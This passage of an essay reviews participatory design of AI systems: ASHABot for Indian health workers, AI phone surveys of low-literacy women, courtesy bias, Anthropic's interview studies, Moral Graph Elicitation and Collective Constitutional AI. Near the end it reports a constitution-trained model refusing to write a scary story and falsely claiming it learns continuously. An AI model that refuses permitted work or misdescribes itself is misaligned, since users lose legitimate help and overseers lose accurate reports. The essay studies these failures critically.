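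The most active user was an exception. When the bot told her that ASHAs help victims of violence get medical care and legal aid, she replied that her job was limited to health. Ramjee and colleagues treat this as a worker preferring incorrect knowledge to a correct answer. She was wrong according to the official manual, but she was paid by the task and might also have been objecting to another duty. A project that shared decisions with her would have had to find out whether she was.

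### From a misheard question to a rule

One of ASHABot's rules came from a problem in the pilot, where field workers' spoken questions often failed because the software misheard them. For example, it transcribed "Antara", a contraceptive injection that lasts three months, as "Anna". The bot then replied that it did not know, and the user could not tell whether it lacked the information or had misheard the question.

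The developers gave the software a short list of words to correct. They also made the bot show its transcript of a spoken question when it cannot answer, so that the worker can rephrase.

ASHAs did read these texts, and some lost confidence in the bot. One who mostly used voice asked her supervisor which vaccine to give instead of asking the bot, in case it misunderstood. Ramjee and colleagues call this transparency a double-edged sword, but here it seems to have worked well, since a vaccine is a good thing to check with a person. However, the rule applies only when the bot fails to answer. If it mishears a question as a different one that it can answer, the worker gets a confident reply and no warning. GPT-4 caught some of these errors unprompted, such as when *saans* (breathing) was misheard as *saas* (mother-in-law) in a question about a baby's slow breathing. It would be safer for the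 bot to repeat back every spoken question about a drug or a dose before answering, though this would make answers slower.

### SMARThealth Pregnancy

The George Institute for Global Health, a medical research organisation, consulted ASHAs earlier in the design of its own chatbot. It was adding the chatbot to SMARThealth Pregnancy, an app that 144 ASHAs were using in a trial in Haryana and Telangana. Its *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype* recounts that the team printed 120 questions on cards and asked groups of ASHAs to sort them into those they heard often, sometimes and never. The team had been tempted to have ChatGPT invent likely questions from the medical guidelines instead. It also showed the ASHAs a short video of the prototype. The ASHAs added questions they found difficult, and the team left with nearly 200. Sorting cards resembles using the Scandinavian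 mock-ups, because saying "nobody asks me that" is much easier than listing everything people ask.

The prototype required typing. At the first field test, one ASHA looked puzzled when asked to type a question, and the next explained that they never typed on their phones and used dictation and voice messages instead. The team added voice input and tested it twice. Typing took much longer than speaking in both states. ASHAs in the Telangana district phrased their questions better aloud, but those in Haryana needed more help, so the developers added a feature that rewords a question.

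The George Institute for Global Health's *Inclusive AI Design in Action* describes a finished design with a read-aloud button and, on every answer, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a space for comments. The ratings could supply preference data easily, but a thumbs-down does not show whether the answer was wrong, too long or unwelcome. A comment would show the reason, if the ASHA could dictate it. Neither account gives figures on use. The trial evaluates the whole programme, so even a good result would not show that the chatbot helped.

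### Two years later

Microsoft later reported that 869 ASHAs had joined ASHABot and that the system had carried more than 24,000 messages. That is about 28 messages per ASHA, compared with 88 in the 2024 study, though some of the newcomers may have only just started.

For *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues spoke to 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan, recruited through Khushi Baby. Nineteen had heard of the bot, but none had used it in the past month. Several confused it with other apps. When the researchers asked one when she had last used it, she talked about her workload. Another said she could not afford the data. The sample is small and comes from one district, but people recruited through the organisation that built the bot ought to be more likely than most to use it. In 2024, a field worker phoned every participant regularly to solve problems and offer encouragement.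 New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front Line Women* describes the more usual outcome, in which a worker's plea for technical help passes along a chain of supervisors and nobody fixes the fault.

The 2024 interviews had given no sign of this. ASHAs praised the bot's convenience, and in 95.7 per cent of their replies to its polls they said an answer had been helpful. Both findings may have been accurate, because people can like a tool while someone is helping them use it and still have no time for it afterwards.

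### How much power the workers had

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised on a US government programme for poor city neighbourhoods, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. Its eight rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein did not count the first two as participation. She called the next three tokenism, because people may be heard without assurance that the decision will change. On the top three rungs, they can negotiate or decide.

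The ASHAs were at the consultation level of this ladder. They supplied questions and later gave opinions, and the team decided what to do with both. The nurse-midwives seem to rank higher, because their majority vote determined what the bot told a worker. But they had no say over the voting rule or how many requests they received, and they could not see the result. They mostly got extra work, which they could refuse only by ignoring it.

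In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They distinguish between consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the system. They found that most projects consult people, often on narrow matters such as the interface. ASHABot fits that description. Ramjee and colleagues cite the review when they warn that larger deployments must avoid tokenism.

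ASHAs could have decided who may read their questions, and nurse-midwives could have set a daily limit on requests, without attending many meetings. One objection to Arnstein's ladder is that it makes more participation look better for everyone, when overworked women may not want another committee. That objection is fair for unpaid participation but weaker against giving workers control over specific decisions like these.

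It is harder to give users a say in which problem to work on. When Sehgal and colleagues invited questions at the end of their sessions, several ASHAs brought up workload, irregular pay and digital reporting, which a chatbot team can do little about. The Norwegian metalworkers could raise such matters with their employer because their project belonged to the union and was not tied to a product.

### Can health workers speak for their patients?

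No patient took part in the ASHABot study, so all information about patients reached the bot through the ASHAs. They are in many ways well placed to provide it, because each serves about 1,000 people, lives among them and hears things that a visiting researcher would not. One told the bot that two women were worried because they had heard that Antara, an injectable contraceptive, causes permanent infertility.

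The health worker asked the bot, "How to make them understand?" It explained that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection does not cause infertility. She showed the reply to the two women, and both came for the injection the next morning. Microsoft likewise presents persuading hesitant women as one of the bot's benefits. But ASHAs receive a payment for each woman they bring to sterilisation, and India has a history of coercive birth control, so Sehgal and colleagues judge counselling by whether the woman could make an informed and voluntary choice, including to refuse. It is unclear from the account whether anyone offered the two women an alternative or asked what they wanted.

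Sehgal and colleagues staged 20 phone calls to see how ASHAs handle such conversations. An actor played a woman seeking advice, and the ASHAs learned only afterwards that the calls were part of a study. In most calls, the ASHA never asked what the caller herself wanted. When one caller asked for help in arguing with her husband and mother-in-law, the ASHA twice said "we will explain" and then asked whether there was any other problem. Another ASHA gave a less honest answer than the bot had given the two women, denying that Antara disturbs periods, which is a well-known side effect.

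The calls were short, scripted and unexpected, and an ASHA who visits a family for years may learn its wishes in ways that a call cannot show. One ASHA described keeping a private phone line open for a woman who could not speak freely at home. Even so, a developer who asks ASHAs what the bot should do about a hesitant patient is likely to get a target such as "give a short reassurance that the worker can repeat". The patient might prefer "name the side effects and the alternatives, and remind the worker to ask what the woman wants". *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a further risk, that health workers defer to an AI system and discount their own expertise. If they do, their later approval of its answers would be weak evidence of their own views and even weaker evidence of their patients' views.

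In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's position shapes what she says for others, but that always refusing to do so would abandon people who have no other voice. She preferred to create conditions for speaking with them where possible. ARMMAN did this when its researchers took a pregnancy chatbot to pregnant women. One who could neither read nor write sent it a voice question unprompted. Another said that she would use it because "no one would insult me at least". Anand thinks she meant doctors and nurses who had brushed her off, and health staff would be unlikely to report that need for her. Direct contact was less useful with a woman in her third pregnancy, who told the same team that she was shy and had never asked questions. Prompting did not change that. An ASHA who had known her for years might have learned more by asking.

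## Interviews with low-literacy women and with 80,000 chatbot users

An ASHA can talk to a handful of women in a day, while a language model can interview thousands of people at once, in many languages. AI interviewers might spare survey researchers the usual choice between a questionnaire that reaches many people and a conversation that follows up on what one person says. Their usefulness for someone like the buffalo keeper in Gujarat would depend largely on whether she stayed on the line and told a machine the truth.

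### Ten questions, asked in six ways

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 women the same ten questions in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, in northern India. All were married adults without an undergraduate degree, and 38 per cent had no formal schooling. The questions began with age and education, moved on to whether the woman could go out alone or spend small sums without permission, and ended with periods, contraception and who decides whether she will have another child.

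| Way of asking | Women | Average share of the ten questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer reads out a printed form | 60 | 46% |
| Web form on a phone, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Web page that speaks each question; the woman taps an answer | 45 | 68% |
| Automated phone call in a neutral voice and standard Hindi | 60 | 74% |
| Phone call from a respectful, conversational AI | 45 | 83% |
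| The same, with local dialect and sounds of attention | 45 | 89% |

The conversational AI spoke slowly, reassured women who hesitated and reminded them that they could skip any question. The last version added everyday forms of address and small responses such as "hmm" and "ji", a polite yes. ASHAs chose much of this. Each of the study's 21 volunteers asked three ASHAs how local people greet one another and which of five synthetic voices sounded right, and the majority decided. These ASHAs' preferences went almost directly into the AI's instructions, so they had more influence than the ASHAs who tested ASHABot. The study does not mention asking women like the respondents for their preferences.

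All 315 women answered the first question, 208 answered the sixth and only 86 answered the tenth. From the fifth question on, about 30 fewer women answered each question than the one before, with no sudden drop when the subject turned to periods. Maurya gives these figures only for the whole sample, so they don't show where the women in each group stopped.

The women were also not randomly assigned to methods. Each volunteer used one method with 15 women, and the methods were assigned to volunteers for practical convenience. Only three volunteers used the most successful version, and they may have been more persuasive or worked in friendlier villages. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers using the same method, but with three or four volunteers per method, only a large difference would have shown up. Differences between volunteers are unlikely to explain the whole gap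 between 46 and 89 per cent. They could easily explain the gap between 83 and 89, which was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the "hmm" and "ji" had any effect.

The low figure for paper is surprising. The women's difficulty with reading cannot have caused it, because a volunteer read those questions aloud and wrote down the replies. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, trained interviewers completed interviews with 97 per cent of eligible women on many of the same subjects. Perhaps volunteers reading from a fixed script interviewed less well than trained interviewers would have. Or perhaps the women did not want to discuss contraception with someone local. In that case the phone call's advantage was privacy, and a trained stranger might have done as well.

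### What a finished survey leaves out

In the phone surveys, a small language model checked only that a woman's reply matched one of the permitted options, so her answer counted towards completion whether or not it was true. Suppose her mother-in-law is in the room when she is asked whether she can spend small amounts without permission. She may say yes to protect the family's reputation, or say whatever will end the call soonest. Skipping the question may be the most honest response, but it lowers her completion score. A kind voice that coaxes her into answering might therefore improve the completion rate while making the data worse.

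Maurya acknowledges that the study did not test whether answers were valid, and proposes checking which questions were skipped and whether answers are consistent. It would also help to have someone each woman trusts repeat a few of the questions in private.

Maurya did not tell the women or the ASHAs that the voice was a machine, on the ground that explaining AI to people who had hardly encountered it might confuse them without extra training. This seems a poor reason for leaving it out of a request for consent, especially in a survey about contraception that no ethics board had formally approved. Because the voice was warm, spoke Hindi and said it understood, many of the women probably thought they were talking to another woman. The study therefore shows only how women respond to a courteous caller, and a planned follow-up will have to test how they respond to one they know is an AI.

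### Two identical phones in Bangalore

The human–computer interaction study *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured courtesy bias with two identical smartphones. The researchers interviewed 450 men, who were either auto-rickshaw drivers on one street in Bangalore or students at an elite science institute. An interviewer showed each man the same 21-second music video on one phone and then the other, and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. In most of the interviews, she mentioned that one phone used her new video player.

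In the first experiment, the clips were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, about 2.5 times as many as the 41 who preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference.

Some of the men met an Indian interviewer who had grown up in the neighbourhood, and others met a white foreign interviewer who needed a translator to speak to the drivers. Drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's phone by 35 to 7 and the local interviewer's by 19 to 9. The students, who were closer to both women in status, preferred the foreign interviewer's phone by 25 to 11 and the local interviewer's by 24 to 14.

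In the second experiment, the researchers degraded one clip by drastically cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When neither interviewer said the clip came from her player, 4 of 50 drivers preferred it. This rose to 18 when the local interviewer said it came from hers, and to 27 when the foreign interviewer did. A team with only the foreign interviewer would have concluded that drivers liked the worse video.

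The additional effect of the foreigner is less certain than the bias itself, because it was statistically significant only in the second experiment, and barely so. She always had a translator with her when she interviewed the drivers, so the effect of her status can't be separated from the effect of a second person being present. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. Dell and colleagues also cite research from rural Kenya, where people may be suspicious of outsiders, so the bias could be reversed there.

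The men's explanations are harder to dismiss as politeness. One student praised the frame rate of one clip, although the two clips were identical, and several drivers also gave detailed reasons. Dell and colleagues think that many participants really saw a better picture. If so, a secret ballot would not have removed the bias, because the men would have voted for the same phone in private. The researchers recommend that interviewers hide any personal connection with what they are testing and ask for facts rather than opinions where possible.

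The same thing could happen when people compare sample answers from a model. If a fieldworker plays a farmer two answers and lets slip that the second comes from "our new version", the farmer may prefer it for that reason alone. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to score that version's style more highly, and no one could tell from the data why people had chosen it.

### When the interviewer is a machine

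People may be franker with a machine because it has no social rank and cannot look disappointed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), which assesses AI voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that people reveal more about sensitive subjects to automated surveys than to human interviewers. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most people who answered its follow-up questions felt at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a person. But comfort is only indirect evidence of honesty, because people who feel comfortable can still describe themselves too favorably.

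The advantage may also shrink as machines become more like people. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots, but also showed slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. The "hmm" and "ji" in the Indian phone calls are human touches that might also increase this bias.

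Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary questionnaire. In a trial run, the researchers switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 with the same instructions, but the interviewer lost focus and asked far too many follow-up questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. A research team that measures its interviewer's bias would therefore have to measure it again after every change of model.

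AI interviewers probably reduce some biases and leave others unchanged or make them worse. A woman may find it easier to talk to one about her periods, but only if she believes nobody is listening. One ASHA deleted her question to ASHABot because she thought a man was writing the replies. When the subject is AI itself, the interviewer is also an example of the product, much like the phone with the new video player. Researchers could test for this bias directly and cheaply. They could tell half of the participants that the interviewer belongs to the company whose assistant they are discussing, and the other half that it belongs to a university, then compare the two groups' opinions.

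### From e-mail to family time

Anthropic (2025) tested an AI interviewer, built on its model Claude, with 1,250 professionals from crowdwork sites. Researchers set the aims of a study, and Claude drafts questions for them to revise. Claude then interviews each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes and helps to analyse the transcripts. Almost 98 per cent of the professionals rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have answered differently because they knew an AI was asking them about AI.

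About 65 per cent of participants said that AI mainly helped them with their tasks, while 35 per cent said that it mainly did the tasks for them. In the company's records of Claude use, the figures were 47 per cent and 49 per cent. The records covered a different group of people, and users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so the gap does not prove that participants overstated their own role, but it is a good reason to check people's accounts against records of what they do.

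Also in December 2025, Anthropic opened the interviewer for a week to people who had held a Claude account for at least two weeks. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers the 80,508 people who took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked each of them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against what they valued.

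Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, some gave completely different answers. A wish to automate e-mail turned out to be a wish for more time with the family. An office worker in Colombia said that greater efficiency had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Claude then sorted each person under one main hope, putting 18.8 per cent under doing better work and 11.1 per cent under gaining free time. If a form had asked only one question, some of the people who wanted free time would presumably have been counted as wanting to do better work.

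The two wishes could lead to different behaviour targets. For illustration, an assistant meant to make people more productive might clear the inbox and then offer to start on next week's report. One meant to give people their evenings back would also clear the inbox, but then say what could wait until tomorrow and stop. Most people would not think to ask for the second, so the follow-up question seems to have revealed something that a form would miss.

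But the question also assumes that a deeper hope lies behind the first answer. Market researchers use a similar technique called laddering, in which they keep asking why a feature matters to a customer until the customer names a personal value. People can nearly always supply one when pressed, and few would be ashamed to say "time with my family." The person with the crowded inbox may just like being good at her job. Anthropic says that many people shifted in this way but gives no number. Researchers could check this by offering people both versions of the assistant a week later and seeing which one they kept using.

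Anthropic notes that the participants were active users who had already found Claude valuable, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Both probably made the answers more positive, and people may have put less effort into the later questions. Anthropic argues, however, that the question order does not explain why many people mentioned both a benefit and the matching harm, such as emotional support and dependence on it. If it did, the pairing should have been about equally common on every subject, but it varied from 1.6 to 3 times the rate expected by chance.

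The study was less global than its 70 languages suggest. Around 38,000 of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe, compared with about 5,000 in South Asia and 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, where a large share of the world's adults without basic literacy live. Some participants were new to computers, including a former butcher in Chile who had touched one only two or three times before he started using AI. But he had an account and could hold a written conversation, whereas the woman with the missing ₹2,000 would have needed someone to set up the account and do the reading and writing for her.

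Several of the concerns people raised have little to do with how a model words its replies. About 22 per cent worried about jobs and the economy, which a company cannot fix by rewriting its model's instructions. Others are closer to things a company could change in the model's behaviour: 26.7 per cent worried about unreliable answers, 11.7 per cent thought AI too restricted, and 10.8 per cent thought it too ready to agree. A company could address both of the last two, since a model can discuss more subjects and also contradict people more often, but someone there has to work out how. Anthropic says that such interviews "help shape how we build Claude", but neither account names a rule the company changed because of the interviews.

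### Asking Americans who do not use AI

For Anthropic's (2026) Public Record survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who did not use AI, and they were more worried than those who did. Seventy per cent of people who did not use AI at all feared that it would eliminate jobs, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day. Sixty-two per cent of those who never used it at work worried that it would leave people unable to think for themselves, compared with 46 per cent of those who used it at work every day. A company that heard only from its own customers would underestimate how common both fears are.

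The survey offered fixed lists of 17 hopes and 20 possible harms, and 48 per cent of respondents put curing diseases among their top three hopes. In the interviews, only 9.4 per cent of Claude users named any benefit to society, including cures, as their main hope. The samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but part of the gap probably arises because people can easily tick "curing diseases" when someone else has thought of it. Open questions show what is already on people's minds rather than what they will endorse when prompted, but neither format reveals much about how a chatbot should answer a frightened patient.

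YouGov recruits from an online panel and weighted the answers so that the sample matched the US population on state, age, sex, education and ethnicity. Weighting can make up for having too few older people with little schooling, but it does so by giving more weight to the ones who are online. If people who never go online want something different, such as a phone number answered by a person, weighting won't reveal it.

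Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed.

### What people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went further than the other interview studies towards a target that a developer could use. They work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, and OpenAI supported the project. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, rests on the idea that people's values show in what they pay attention to when they make a choice. They tried it with 500 Americans, a sample chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, who took about 15 minutes each:

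1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons of the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or who else does. Each time, it asks what that person paid attention to.
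3. GPT-4 writes the answers up as a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can edit it.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If most readers agree, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The network of cards and arrows is the moral graph.

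Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. To find the best value for a situation, the researchers use PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if the value it comes from also has arrows pointing to it. If people judge B wiser than A, and D wiser than B, both judgements raise D's score, even if nobody has compared D with A.

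When answering the abortion question, a chatbot cannot follow both "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader." The interviews uncovered concerns behind these positions that it can easily act on together, such as encouraging the girl to make her own choice and helping her find people with more experience of life. Someone who believes that abortion is murder might object that this leaves out the main point, but participants whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented by their values as the others did.

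Asking about attention also seems well suited to finding needs that people can't state. The buffalo keeper has no rule about how an assistant should handle a sick animal, but she could probably recall what she looked at the last time one stopped eating. The later steps would suit her less, because each item on the cards begins with an abstract noun in capitals, such as "CLARITY" or "OPPORTUNITIES", and somebody would have to read the items to her and explain them.

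The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had won. On comparable questions, they gave higher ratings than two other groups, who had voted on short written statements instead. But these ratings may be inflated, because the participants had just spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer that wrote up their values in flattering terms. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same character sketch. Each believed it had been written for them, and they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Klingefjord and colleagues could test for a similar effect by showing some participants a stranger's card and asking how well it represented them.

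Participants were as likely to choose a card written for a different question (38.3 per cent) as one written for their own (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so general that they fit almost anything, which would be a problem for a method meant to give detailed guidance. There is also some evidence, from one value on one question, that the graph brings out relevant experience. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

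The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging its argument for a value as well as the value itself, and the stories may have persuaded some of them. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using real accounts from participants instead. They also left out about 4 per cent of conflicts because they could find no value that both sides would accept as wiser. All the participants were American, and nobody knows whether people in Nigeria or China would agree as readily on what counts as wisdom. The interviews asked what a person should attend to when giving advice, but an AI adviser may need different values from a human one. When the study appeared, the team had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they did not know whether users would prefer such a model's answers.

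## Collective Constitutional AI: a model trained on principles from the American public

Before the moral graph appeared, Anthropic had trained a model on principles that members of the public wrote and voted for. It did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say in new technology. In their method, Collective Constitutional AI, people vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and staff turn the most widely accepted ones into a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from a group in this way. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution to compare behaviour with and without the public's contribution.

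### A thousand Americans and a voting site

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Anthropic had also considered advertising on social media, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and recruiting more people through their members, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), its announcement of the results. Anthropic chose a national sample as a manageable first step.

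The participants voted on Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan's government had used in 2015 to look for common ground on regulating Uber. Polis shows one short statement at a time, and the participant picks "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". Participants can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to one another. This prevents hostile exchanges, but it means nobody has to give a reason for their vote.

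The team changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The on-screen instructions asked for 40 votes in total. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The reported average of 34 votes each implies about 1,125 voters, presumably including participants the team later removed as invalid.

In pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise, so the team started the site with 21 seed statements, seven of them adapted from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have affected the outcome much, since only the first few voters would have seen mostly seeds. But at least nine of the 21 seeds are in the final list of principles almost word for word, some merged with similar statements, which suggests that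 they did affect it. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic uses one of the five, on freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, as one of its two examples of how the public's principles resemble its own. The participants did vote for these statements, so they belong on the list, but the two sets of principles are similar partly because the team supplied statements from Anthropic's constitution.

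### What the moderators took out

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria the team had set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, requests that no constitution could fulfil, and requests about product features rather than values. The removed statements included "The AI should report illegal activity" and a request that the AI keep up with current events. Where they could, the moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them.

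Excluding features makes sense in a training experiment, because a principle cannot give a model today's news. But someone like the buffalo keeper in Gujarat might have asked for an assistant that works over an ordinary phone call, or one that hides her questions from the next person to use the phone. The moderators would probably have deleted both requests because they describe product features. People who struggle to use a service at all are likely to have many needs of this kind.

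### How the votes became a score

The team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. Polis's software first compares everyone's votes, places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into clusters. Here it produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team cleaned the data. The score for a statement *s* is

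$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated share of group *g* that agrees with the statement. The formula multiplies these shares together, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Only agreement counts, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree". A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

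The three statements below are invented. The overall figures assume that all 1,094 people in the two groups voted.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Group-aware consensus | Overall agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 | 86.2% | Out |
| 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.740 | 86.0% | In |
| 99% | 70% | 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693 | 88.8% | Out |

The only statement to pass has the least support overall. It scores higher under the formula because the two groups support it equally, while nearly a third of group B does not agree with the other statements.

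*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which considers AI alignment in terms of legal theory, objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite how the formula works, because about 107 members of the smaller group, a tenth of all voters, could block a statement by not agreeing with it, even if everyone in the larger group agreed. But the formula protects only people who vote alike often enough for the software to put them in a group of their own. Blind participants, for example, were probably scattered across both groups, where their votes would hardly change either percentage.

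The formula also cannot help a minority get a rule included. If a rule matters a great deal to a few people and everyone else passes because they have never thought about it, the rule scores badly. A statement about shared phones might well have failed for this reason.

The scores are not accurate to three decimal places. With 275 statements, each received at most about 139 votes on average, of which roughly 49 would have come from group B. With that many votes, a score of 0.740 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The median score was 0.70, just below the threshold, so chance probably determined whether many statements passed. The scores also depend on the number of groups. If the software had found three groups and 86 per cent of each had agreed with a statement, it would have scored 0.636 and failed.

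The team based the threshold on the length of Anthropic's constitution. It counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution's 58 principles, split the public's statements into ideas in the same way, and accepted the highest-scoring ones until it had 95 ideas. It worried that training might fail with a constitution of a very different length. The precaution was reasonable, but it meant that the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas the team accepted.

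### From statements to training principles

Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two answers, so the team rewrote "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turns every prohibition into a preference, so if both answers are racist, the model still chooses the less racist one. Three people also merged statements that made the same point. Anthropic is not sure this was right, because keeping the duplicates would have better reflected the majority's views.

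The result was 75 principles with equal weight. The principle "Choose the response that has the least jealousy towards humans" therefore counts as much as the one on being as truthful as possible. An engineer would learn very little from some principles, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile".

About half of the ideas overlap with Anthropic's. The public's list has more about impartiality and accessibility, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Two participants' statements led to a principle favouring asking for clarification when the model is unsure what the user wants. This is similar to the rule for sick animals, but it might not help the buffalo keeper, because her question sounds clear and the model has to know about cattle to realise that something is missing.

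Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* also shows that the company's constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western backgrounds or less industrialised countries, while the public's has none. The seed statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives and another about putting marginalised communities first, but neither is among the public's 75 principles, presumably because they scored too low. American voters had little reason to think about farmers in India who might use the same model, and on paper at least, the company's staff did more for these absent users than the public did.

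### Two models that differed only in their constitution

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its small model at the time. Both used the same data, settings and random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions. The training was harder than the team expected. Early versions answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness. Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method, which is discouraging for any community that wants to train its own model.

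Anthropic also trained both models on the same practice questions, which it calls "likely a mistake". During training, another model compares pairs of answers to these questions. If few of the questions involve a disabled user or an unclear request, the principles on those subjects have little effect.

The results are for small models from 2023. The model with the public's constitution scored 72.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6 per cent on a set of school maths problems. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 72.4 and 85.2 per cent. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which means it would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

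The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test with questions that the model lacks the information to answer. One describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book an Uber, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested, with especially large drops for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". The principle on accessibility may explain part of the drop for disability. The many principles on objectivity may also have made the model more likely to answer that there isn't enough information.

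That caution also affected a test that compares how a model and Americans answer opinion polls. Although it was trained on the public's principles, the model resembled the public slightly less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion. This should not count as a failure, because people who ask for an impartial assistant may not want one that shares their views.

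None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues offer only examples, which come from prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences between the models. When a user called the weather "squirbly", the public's model asked what the word meant, in line with the principle on clarification. It also explained at length why the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view.

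The model did worse in other examples. It refused to write a scary story, apparently because of a principle that favours the "least scary" response. The people who voted for that principle were probably thinking of frightening machines rather than ghost stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said it was learning continuously and getting smarter with more data, while the other model correctly said that it did not learn from experience. Huang and colleagues link the false claim to a principle about learning from mistakes, but the same constitution has several principles about telling the truth. The team left the model to resolve such conflicts.

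The model also said it agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, but then argued that withholding uncertain information could limit transparency, which is close to the opposite. A model's statements about a principle are therefore poor evidence of whether the model follows it. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour. A voter who had seen the refusal to write a scary story could have said whether she had meant that.

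### Who could not take part

Before the vote, people answered two multiple-choice questions about what they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and what news they had read in the last four months. Only those who selected generative AI in both answers could take part. Anthropic added this filter because the pilots had produced confused and off-topic statements, even after the team tried explaining the subject in other ways. The example it published of such a statement begins "The first time you have a chance at the top" and never mentions AI. This looks more like someone tapping a phone's suggested words than someone new to chatbots. A simple attention check might have removed such statements while keeping newcomers who were making an effort.

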